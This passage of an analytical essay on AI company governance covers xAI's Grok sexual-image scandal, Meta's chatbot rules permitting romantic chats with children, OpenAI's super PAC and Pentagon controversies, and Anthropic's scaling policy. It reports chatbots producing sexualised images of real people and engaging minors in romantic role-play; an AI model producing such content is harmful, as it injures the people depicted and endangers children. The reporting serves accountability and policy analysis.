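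None of this is sworn testimony, and some of these sources may have left on bad terms. But their accounts agree with one another and with Musk's public posts. In August 2025 he promoted Grok's "spicy mode" by arguing that such content had helped technologies like VHS succeed. During the scandal he reposted bikini pictures of himself and others. It seems likely that he wanted looser limits on sexual content and that staff knew it. There is no evidence that he wanted sexual images of children.

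Musk does not appear to have answered the claims about the meeting or the warnings. He and xAI did not respond to the Post, and CNN received an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies". In public he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed any bugs that hostile users exploited to get round its limits. He warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

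Musk has a point about over-censoring. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan images to detect children and make the model more cautious, but that this slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. A chief executive has to weigh those drawbacks against the harm. The problem at xAI seems to be that the people who understood the harm had no way to make Musk wait, and that the looser product was good for business. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December.

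### Regulators and the move to SpaceX

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026. India's technology ministry ordered X to conduct a "governance-level review" of Grok, one of the few official demands that concerned how the company makes decisions. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter. The Maryland attorney general's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists what a large coalition of states wanted, including a way for X users to stop Grok from editing their pictures.

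European regulators have been slower. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January, and in December *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the case as an unfinished test of EU law. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation and published an update on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was acquiring xAI, which had earlier acquired X. At least 11 engineers and two co-founders said that week that they were leaving, and Musk suggested this was part of a reorganisation. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, had begun advertising for more safety staff after the scandal. But in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.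 In July the company sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok, which fits its view that people who misuse the tool are to blame.

The company's public tone has changed more clearly. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" in a statement and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections. Virginia disputes this, alleging that limiting generation to paying users in January "simply made that generation profitable".

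Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. SpaceX could easily afford the $25 million that 10,000 violations would bring, so the state's requests for a court order and for the companies' gains may matter more. New Mexico's suit, filed on 1 December, also names Musk personally. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports the state's allegation that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, and that management dismissed or ignored them. No court has tested these claims, but unlike the state AI safety laws, the suit could make the chief executive personally liable.

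### Sign-off when the owner decides

An employee who bypasses a review breaks a rule that the company presumably wants kept. Management can undo the edit, restrict who can make future ones, and dismiss the employee. These problems are fairly easy to solve, and software companies solved most of them long ago by requiring a second engineer to approve each change.

Musk's position is different because the second engineer works for him. If he wants an instruction in the prompt, it is hard to see how it could be unauthorised. If he complains about a restriction in a meeting, staff may loosen it without an order. The term "executive freelancing" hardly fits, since he did not clearly share the decision right with anyone. The nearest thing to a breach is that Grok made sexualised pictures of real people on request while xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of them.

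Fama and Jensen's exception for small firms run by their owners doesn't fit either. Musk's companies are not small, and the usual argument for trusting an owner's judgement is that he bears the losses from his decisions. Here the worst losses fell on women and children in other people's photographs, so that argument doesn't apply, however much of the company Musk owns.

A sign-off rule could still help such an owner. It would catch mistakes like the July update, and it might protect him from his worst impulses if he agreed in advance to wait a day before loosening a safeguard. It would also leave a record of who warned him and what he replied. Because that record would help a state prove a wilful violation, an owner has a reason not to keep one, so a legislature or a court would probably have to require it.

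An approval requirement would bind Musk only if the approver were someone he could not dismiss. SpaceX's directors might in principle fill that role, though they would have to refuse the man who runs both SpaceX and xAI. So far, only outside pressure has visibly changed his decisions. Staff warned repeatedly about the image tools before the launch, but X blocked the edits about two weeks after the public outcry began.

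## Meta's chatbot rules: sign-off by several departments, 2025–2026

Meta's best-known chatbot failure was that its rules let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Unlike in the Grok cases, the rules were part of a long rulebook that several departments had approved, and as far as outsiders can tell, nobody had skipped the review.

Meta runs an assistant, Meta AI, inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with chatbot characters, some of which it built as companions. By May 2025, nearly a billion people were using the assistant each month, according to a letter about the companions published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). Meta's safety framework covers severe, large-scale risks, so other rules had to cover how a chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old.

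### What the departments approved

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was genuine. Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

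According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, Meta's rules let a chatbot have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and praise a child's looks. One of the approved examples involved an eight-year-old. The chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had evidently considered age and chosen a cutoff, so the passage doesn't look like a drafting mistake.

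After Reuters sent questions in August, Meta removed the parts of the document that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document.

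Stone's explanation offers little reassurance about the sign-off. If the examples contradicted Meta's policies, several departments and the chief ethicist had approved a document that broke the company's own rules. But if they meant to allow these conversations, the examples were not an error. Messages from 2024 that later came out in court mention work on romance chatbots for users under 18, which makes a drafting mistake less likely.

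Meta also had earlier chances to notice the passages, which stayed in the document until August 2025. In April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and in May the attorneys general cited that report in their letter. Anyone accountable for the document would have had a strong reason to reread it in April.

### Approvals without an owner

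A RACI chart would have shown one Accountable person for the standards. Reuters named the departments that approved them and one officer, but nobody who answered for the whole document. This suggests that nobody was accountable for it, though there may have been someone Reuters did not name. Meta also named nobody when it disowned the examples, and the slow correction is consistent with nobody being accountable.

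Each approver could have signed off in good conscience. A lawyer would naturally ask whether a response exposed Meta to a lawsuit, a policy specialist how politicians would react, and an engineer whether contractors could apply the rule consistently. None of them would necessarily ask whether a chatbot should romance a child. The chief ethicist seems the obvious person to raise that question, but may have assumed that specialists had already settled the rules on children. This account is plausible but unconfirmed, because Reuters did not report what each approver read or checked.

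Another rule looks like the product of this kind of checking. It allowed Meta AI to write an article falsely alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided that it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. The disclaimer makes sense if the worry is libel, but it doesn't explain why Meta would want its assistant to write the article.

Habit may also have played a part. Meta had spent many years deciding which of its users' posts to leave up, and there is a good case for tolerance in that job. The chatbot standards were similarly tolerant, since the responses they allowed were not meant to be "ideal or even preferable". But Meta itself produces the chatbot's answers, and Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out to Reuters that producing troubling material differs from letting a user post it.

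The approvals may even have discouraged people from challenging the mistake. A contractor who was uneasy about the passage could see that the lawyers and the chief ethicist had accepted it, and would probably have concluded that the matter was closed.

### What the filings say about Zuckerberg

The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, concerns earlier decisions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. A January 2026 filing in that case made public internal messages about Meta's chatbot companions, which the company had released in early 2024. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis, describes the messages. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the state cited, and their accounts of his views come from employees who relayed them at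 the time.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults have romances with characters under 18. He did not think it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because the product "sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

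Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to keep adults from using under-18 characters for romance. But according to a meeting summary dated 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its policy around choice and "non-censorship".

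Staff also proposed parental controls, which Zuckerberg rejected, according to messages between two employees in March. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision".

The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even those documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit companions and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

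Stone has a point, since lawyers choose the messages that help their case, and the February message supports his account. But that message doesn't rebut the claim about parental controls. If that claim is right, Zuckerberg overrode his staff's advice, as he was entitled to do, but the only record of it is an employee's report of what other managers said he had decided. Those managers might have overstated his view to win an argument, and few colleagues would have gone to the chief executive to check. Murati did check a similar claim at OpenAI, about legal advice.

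The romance rule for adults suggests a problem other than an override. By Meta's account, Zuckerberg and the safety staff agreed on the direction he gave. More than a year later, the *Wall Street Journal* still found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots. Some users may have created characters in breach of the rules, but it appears that nobody took responsibility for making sure the direction took effect.

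The messages do not tie Zuckerberg to the content standards. Staff who knew he wanted fewer restrictions might have written permissive rules without being asked, but that is speculation.

His sworn testimony about another product gives some idea of how he weighs such warnings. In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, he discussed his decision to lift a temporary ban on Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery (Fortune, 2026). He said he cared "a lot about not cracking down" on how people express themselves, and that the anecdotal examples had not convinced him the filters would clearly do harm. The first reason matches the non-censorship language in the February summary. Reviewers of a new product would struggle to meet the standard of proof implied by the second, because before a launch they have little except anecdotes and judgement.

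### The verdict, the order and the settlements

New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial in two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claims under the state's consumer law. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided the public nuisance claim without a jury. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, found Meta liable and ordered it to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people.

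The case was mainly about how Instagram and Facebook hold teenagers' attention and connect them with predatory adults, and chatbots were a small part of it. Biedscheid was unimpressed with Meta's evidence on chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate such interactions with someone under 18, which is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted two and a half years earlier.

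Meta was the only defendant, and Biedscheid made no finding about Zuckerberg's part in the chatbot decisions. He also did not require Meta to put a particular person in charge of carrying out the chatbot order. He did require Meta to name a contact for the state's investigators of internet crimes against children, and to make sure they always have that person's current phone number and email address.

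The state had also asked for an outside monitor, but Biedscheid refused because he found its account of what the monitor would measure extremely vague. Meta must instead report to the court twice a year for five years, and he may still appoint a monitor if one requirement keeps causing disputes. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, noted that the measures cover only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline to introduce them, and that it plans to appeal.

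Most other states settled on 26 August. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) put the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas at more than $1 billion. The California Attorney General said the states' lawsuit was about features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. The main agreement needed a court's approval. Meta (2026) said its terms included daily time limits, blocks on night-time use and new controls for parents. Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that it did not go as far as what New Mexico had already won. Florida also stayed out, and Newsday reported that its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts". Settlements this large will get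 a board's attention, but they usually don't establish who inside the company decided what.

Meta had already changed teenagers' access to its chatbots. In January 2026, the week before the New Mexico filing became public, it said it had removed their access to AI companions entirely until it built a new version. In July, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported the plan to warn parents. In October, Meta added parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). They can also restrict their teenagers' activity, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

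Parents got something like the controls that staff had reportedly pushed for in March 2024, but only after press investigations, a jury verdict and a court order. Meta may have planned some of these changes anyway, but the timing suggests that outside pressure mattered more than the staff's advice.

### Whether more signatures would have helped

Another signature on the content standards would probably have done little, and it could have made a careful reading less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading all 200 pages closely takes effort worth 3 to a reviewer, and that a harmful rule costs every reviewer 10 in embarrassment if it gets through, whoever missed it. A lone reviewer will read the document. With several reviewers, the free-riding that Aghion and Tirole expect among overseers sets in. If each of n reviewers skips it with probability s, they settle at the point where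 the effort of reading equals the expected loss from skipping:

3 = 10 × sⁿ⁻¹.

With two reviewers, each one's chance of not reading the document, s, is 0.3, so the chance that neither reads it is 0.3², or 9%. With four, s rises to about 0.67, and the chance that nobody reads it is about 20%. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one of the four answers for the document and would lose 10, while the others would lose only 1. The others won't read it, but that person always will. This is a decent argument for RACI's rule of one accountable person.

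The example assumes any careful reader would spot the harmful rule and object, but reviewers know different things, so it matters whose signature is missing. Reuters did not say whether the child safety staff were among the public policy approvers. If they were not, sign-off from Sinha or Davis would have been far more useful than sign-off from another lawyer.

Parental controls are a harder case because senior people had already asked for them and, if the messages are accurate, Zuckerberg refused. Sign-off from more of his employees would not have changed who had the final say.

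Meta would have done better to make one person accountable for what its chatbots say to children, with the power to hold back a rule or a product. That person would need to test the chatbots as well as read the standards, since journalists reported the sexual role-play more than three months before anyone published the rules. Zuckerberg could still overrule that person, who might be blamed for his decisions unless he had to overrule them in writing.

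## A super PAC and a Pentagon contract at OpenAI, 2025–2026

Reviews of models, prompts and chatbot rules leave out much of what a senior leader can do. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC opposing politicians who wanted stricter AI laws. In February 2026 Sam Altman took about three days to agree to supply models for the US military's classified work. Neither act involved releasing a new model, so no release review applied, but both were relevant to OpenAI's safety promises.

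### The president's donation

A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, so long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, which launched in 2025, supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want tighter rules. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), drawing on the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the group announced a $50 million donation from Brockman and his wife, Anna, half to be given in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, so the couple gave about a third of the total. Most of the rest came from the venture capital firm Andreessen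 Horowitz.

The fund's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and he narrowly lost his primary in June. Groups that favour stronger safeguards spent more than twice as much supporting him, so his loss can't be attributed simply to the fund's spending.

That same month, OpenAI declared its support for "thoughtful regulation", rigorous testing and strong safety standards in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that the company had also begun to suggest that the RAISE Act and laws in California and Illinois could set the standard for federal law. OpenAI's president had therefore helped pay for a campaign against the author of a law that OpenAI was suggesting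 as a federal standard.

Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all regulation, saying it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. That position is coherent, since one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws. But in 2025 the fund and its affiliate spent $10 million calling for federal law to override the states' AI laws, when there was no comprehensive federal law to replace them.

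### "In a personal capacity"

In February 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told staff that the company would not fund super PACs or similar non-profits, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Employees could support whomever they liked. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just given $20 million to a group that campaigns for more AI regulation. That donation came from Anthropic itself, and the company had to defend it.

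In the June statement, OpenAI applied the same policy to Brockman. It said that the couple had dealt with Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", that OpenAI did not direct the fund or have visibility into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

The argument seems sound on the narrow question of whose money it was. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Transformer that neither the fund nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and no public record contradicts him.

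Lehane, the executive who speaks for OpenAI on regulation, told WIRED that he had helped set up Leading the Future and had generally consulted with Brockman on his political giving. OpenAI replied that Lehane gave advice when the fund was starting and has no current involvement. Even by that account, he helped create a fund that the company says is separate from it. Transformer also reported a belief in AI policy circles that Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the fund's two leaders. OpenAI and the fund did not deny this when asked, but a rumour and a missing denial are weak evidence.

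Nathan Leamer, who runs the fund's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. He later told it that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the fund's leaders and not with him. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president, Brockman. If so, there was no secret payment, but someone near the top of the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

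Brockman himself had encouraged that reading. Attack of the Fanboy, citing a WIRED interview, reported that he tied his donations to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". The donations included another $25 million for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Before 2025, his largest political gift had been $5,400. It is hard to claim that an executive is acting in a private capacity when he donates to advance the company's mission and the donations concern the laws that govern the company.

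### The second payment

Employees pressed Lehane about the fund at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute and by then chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for staff, according to Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was happy that OpenAI had released the statement, and another researcher was glad to have something to show to congressional staff.

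About ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the fund kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it", and that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

By July, seven current OpenAI employees had already given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. The Brockmans had given Leading the Future more than 100 times what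 the seven employees gave Guardrails Alliance.

Guardrails Alliance credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and the title of Lovely's article credits employees. Brockman also seems to have had doubts. In a May *Wall Street Journal* interview cited by Stan, he said he did not agree with all of the fund's spending decisions. The timing also suggests he had doubts, since Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March and it was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. But the delay might have had an administrative cause, and employees may have complained to Brockman earlier than the published accounts show. His own doubts and pressure from employees probably both mattered.

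Despite the reversal, the fund's network still had $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Brockman never announced his decision, and it became public only when the *New York Times* reported it on 30 September. Until then, a candidate deciding whether to support an AI safety bill had reason to expect another $25 million to go to the other side.

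Employees may have achieved more on OpenAI's own policy. They had objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI withdrew that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Build American AI soon endorsed the stronger bill too, and Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-author. OpenAI's views may have influenced the fund after all, or all of them may have noticed that voters were turning against the industry.

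### Is it the employer's business?

Many people would say that what Brockman does with his own money is not OpenAI's business, and there are good reasons for this view. A company that could veto Brockman's donation could also veto Cerón Uribe's, and it would be much more likely to block a research engineer than its president. California's labour code also limits employers' control over their employees' political activities, so a ban might not survive a legal challenge.

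But a company can take an interest in a donation it doesn't control. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit focused on corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when executives' personal politics overlap with its business or regulatory interests. This overlap is much larger for a president than for a researcher. Brockman helps decide what OpenAI does, so a legislator can reasonably treat his spending as a clue to what the company wants. He also has power over the people who might object. In August, he told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

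Lehane kept OpenAI out of super PACs because he wanted the company to control its political spending. That reason also counts against treating Brockman's gift as purely private, since the gift brought OpenAI the bad publicity of backing a super PAC without any control over the PAC's actions.

Two modest rules would have helped. Senior executives would tell the board before making a large gift to any group that campaigns on how the company is regulated, and the company's policy staff would stay out of such gifts entirely. Neither rule would stop anyone from giving. The second probably matters more here, because Lehane's part in setting up the fund did the most to undermine the "personal capacity" argument.

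Brockman's donation was not executive freelancing, because it did not commit OpenAI to anything and nobody else there had a right to decide how he spent his savings. The company's rules allowed the donation, and the problem was that they treated a president like any other employee.

### Three days in February

Altman's agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was company business from the start. It grew out of the department's dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first AI model in the military's most sensitive systems. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum.

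| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Altman speaks to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, and they have a rough framework within a day |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Altman tells staff that a deal is emerging, then announces it a few hours later |
| 28 February | OpenAI publishes part of the contract, and Altman answers questions on X |
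| 2 March | Altman tells staff that he should not have rushed, and OpenAI publishes amended wording |
| 7 March | Caitlin Kalinowski announces her resignation |

Accounts differ on who called whom when the two men first spoke. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Altman called Michael. Hvylya, citing the *New Yorker*, quoted Michael as saying that he called Altman because he urgently needed alternatives to Anthropic. The difference bears on Altman's motives, because he has said that he wanted to calm the dispute, but in Michael's version the conversation was about replacing Anthropic. Altman may have wanted to do both. That week he also wrote to staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

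It is harder to establish whom Altman consulted. Two of OpenAI's national security leads, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, spoke alongside him at the staff meeting on 27 February, according to a source who was there (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety, defended the deal in public that weekend. So Altman had specialists on his side by the time of the announcement, but this does not show who reviewed the terms beforehand. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names nobody who approved the agreement and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee, though either group may have seen it. Most employees seem to have heard that a deal was possible a few hours before they read that it was done.

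OpenAI's best answer is that it prepared for much longer than it negotiated. It says it worked hard on its safeguards and stayed out of classified work until it thought they were ready.

### The red lines and the wording

OpenAI announced that nobody could use its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The restrictions in the contract wording it published were narrower.

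The restriction on weapons applied only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the department can change its own policies at any time. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen it. Bullock did not think the published text required the department to follow its existing weapons policy forever, but he said nobody could judge the limits properly without the whole contract. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the rest.

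The contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but this did not cover location records or browsing histories that an agency buys from a data broker. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and added "window dressing".

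OpenAI relied on engineering as much as on the contract's wording. It would run the models only in its own cloud set-up, with software to block prompts that crossed a red line and cleared OpenAI staff to help supervise. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Barak thought people at Anthropic had unrealistic hopes for what a contract could do. He has a point, because a company that runs the model can refuse a request, while one that relies on a contract may never learn of a breach. However, someone still has to decide what the software blocks. If it blocks a use that the contract permits, the department has grounds to complain. Altman told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused, which would settle the matter if the full contract says so.

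The cloud set-up is also a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI argued that such weapons would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. But a model in a distant data centre can still be used in targeting decisions, and Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it as inadequate.

### What three more days achieved

During the questions on X, Mulligan wrote that OpenAI could not protect against a government agency buying commercially available data. Altman went back to Michael, and by Monday the two sides had agreed on wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans through such data. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026)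 reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

Bullock said the new text significantly improved the surveillance terms but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The text still applies only to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the department could argue that it does not cover information about Americans found in a search for somebody else.

The amendment is good evidence that OpenAI's haste weakened the original terms. OpenAI got better terms within three days, even though it had already announced the deal and would have found it embarrassing to withdraw. It could probably have got them by waiting until Monday to announce. The public anger may have helped, since it gave the department a reason to show it had no plans to spy on Americans. But Altman could have predicted that anger, because Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar protection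 against the use of bought data, and its talks had just collapsed partly over that issue.

Military need does not explain the rush either. The department had six months to phase out Claude, and according to Hvylya, OpenAI did not yet have the accreditation required for the classified systems. Altman said he feared that the dispute would damage the whole industry and might lead the government to nationalise an AI company or force one to supply it. His fear had some basis, since the department had moved that week to blacklist Anthropic, an American company, as a "supply-chain risk". A quick deal might have eased the dispute, and OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. The deal also gave OpenAI business that Anthropic had lost that day.

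Altman admitted on Saturday that the deal was "definitely rushed". On Monday he told staff that OpenAI should not have hurried to get it out on Friday, and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. He acknowledged problems with the deal's timing and appearance, but did not say that somebody else should have had to approve it.

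### Kalinowski's resignation

Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, joined from Meta in November 2024. When she resigned, she wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post she said the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* quotes her calling this "a governance concern first and foremost". She said she had deep respect for Altman.

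She left five days after OpenAI published the amendment, which fits her explanation that she objected to how the company had made the decision. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a workable path for national security work and made its red lines clear, according to WBHM's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. That reply does not address her objection, because OpenAI could have chosen the right red lines and still announced the deal too early.

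Altman does not seem to have exceeded his authority. A chief executive can normally sign a contract, and OpenAI had published no rule giving anyone else the right to approve this one. Kalinowski's complaint is better understood as a request for such a rule. The Safety and Security Committee might be the natural holder of that right, since it can already require safety measures. OpenAI would have to bring the committee any agreement that opens up a new kind of high-risk use before announcing it. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned employees. That would be a reasonable substitute for publishing the contract, which the company says it cannot release.

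### Employee pressure as a check

Staff objected loudly to both acts, and both leaders made some concessions. Brockman could withhold the money he had not yet paid, but he could not get back the $25 million he had already given. OpenAI could only disown the donation, since the company had not made it. Altman could reopen the contract because he had made it on the company's behalf, but he could hardly have withdrawn from it altogether without starting a fight of his own with the department.

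Employees have this influence because they are hard to replace and can find work elsewhere. OpenAI's leaders had seen in November 2023 what a threat of mass resignation could do. But it is unclear how much employees contributed to either correction. During the Pentagon dispute, customers were also leaving, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Brockman's fund had become so unpopular that about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked their party's leaders to refuse its money.

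Employee pressure can work as a safeguard only if staff find out in time. They heard about the Pentagon deal too late to affect its first version, and the fund had received the Brockmans' first $25 million months before they confronted Lehane. The pressure can also favor the chief executive, as in 2023, when employees used it against the board to bring Altman back.

Employee opposition also depends on leaders who tolerate it. In July Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations to Guardrails Alliance suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Three months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

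## Anthropic's scaling policy: a named officer and rules that can be rewritten

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has published a rule that a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must check major contracts against the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026. The policy has made Anthropic more cautious at least once, but one amendment removed its best-known promise, to stop training if the company's safeguards fell behind.

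### Two executives and a trust

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision afterwards. Not every new model comes with a Risk Report, so the officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or release one.

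The Trust has a veto in one situation. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model, and the argument that it adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway plays a major role in that decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. No launch at OpenAI requires its board committee's consent, so Anthropic's rule is stronger on this point. However, the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the officer, who would therefore decide whether the argument played a major role. An officer who wanted to avoid the Trust's veto could present the same decision as resting on Claude's own safeguards.

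The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve, the officer can block a launch, but nothing in the policy protects the officer from dismissal by the chief executive. Fama and Jensen would want such a dismissal to require the board's consent.

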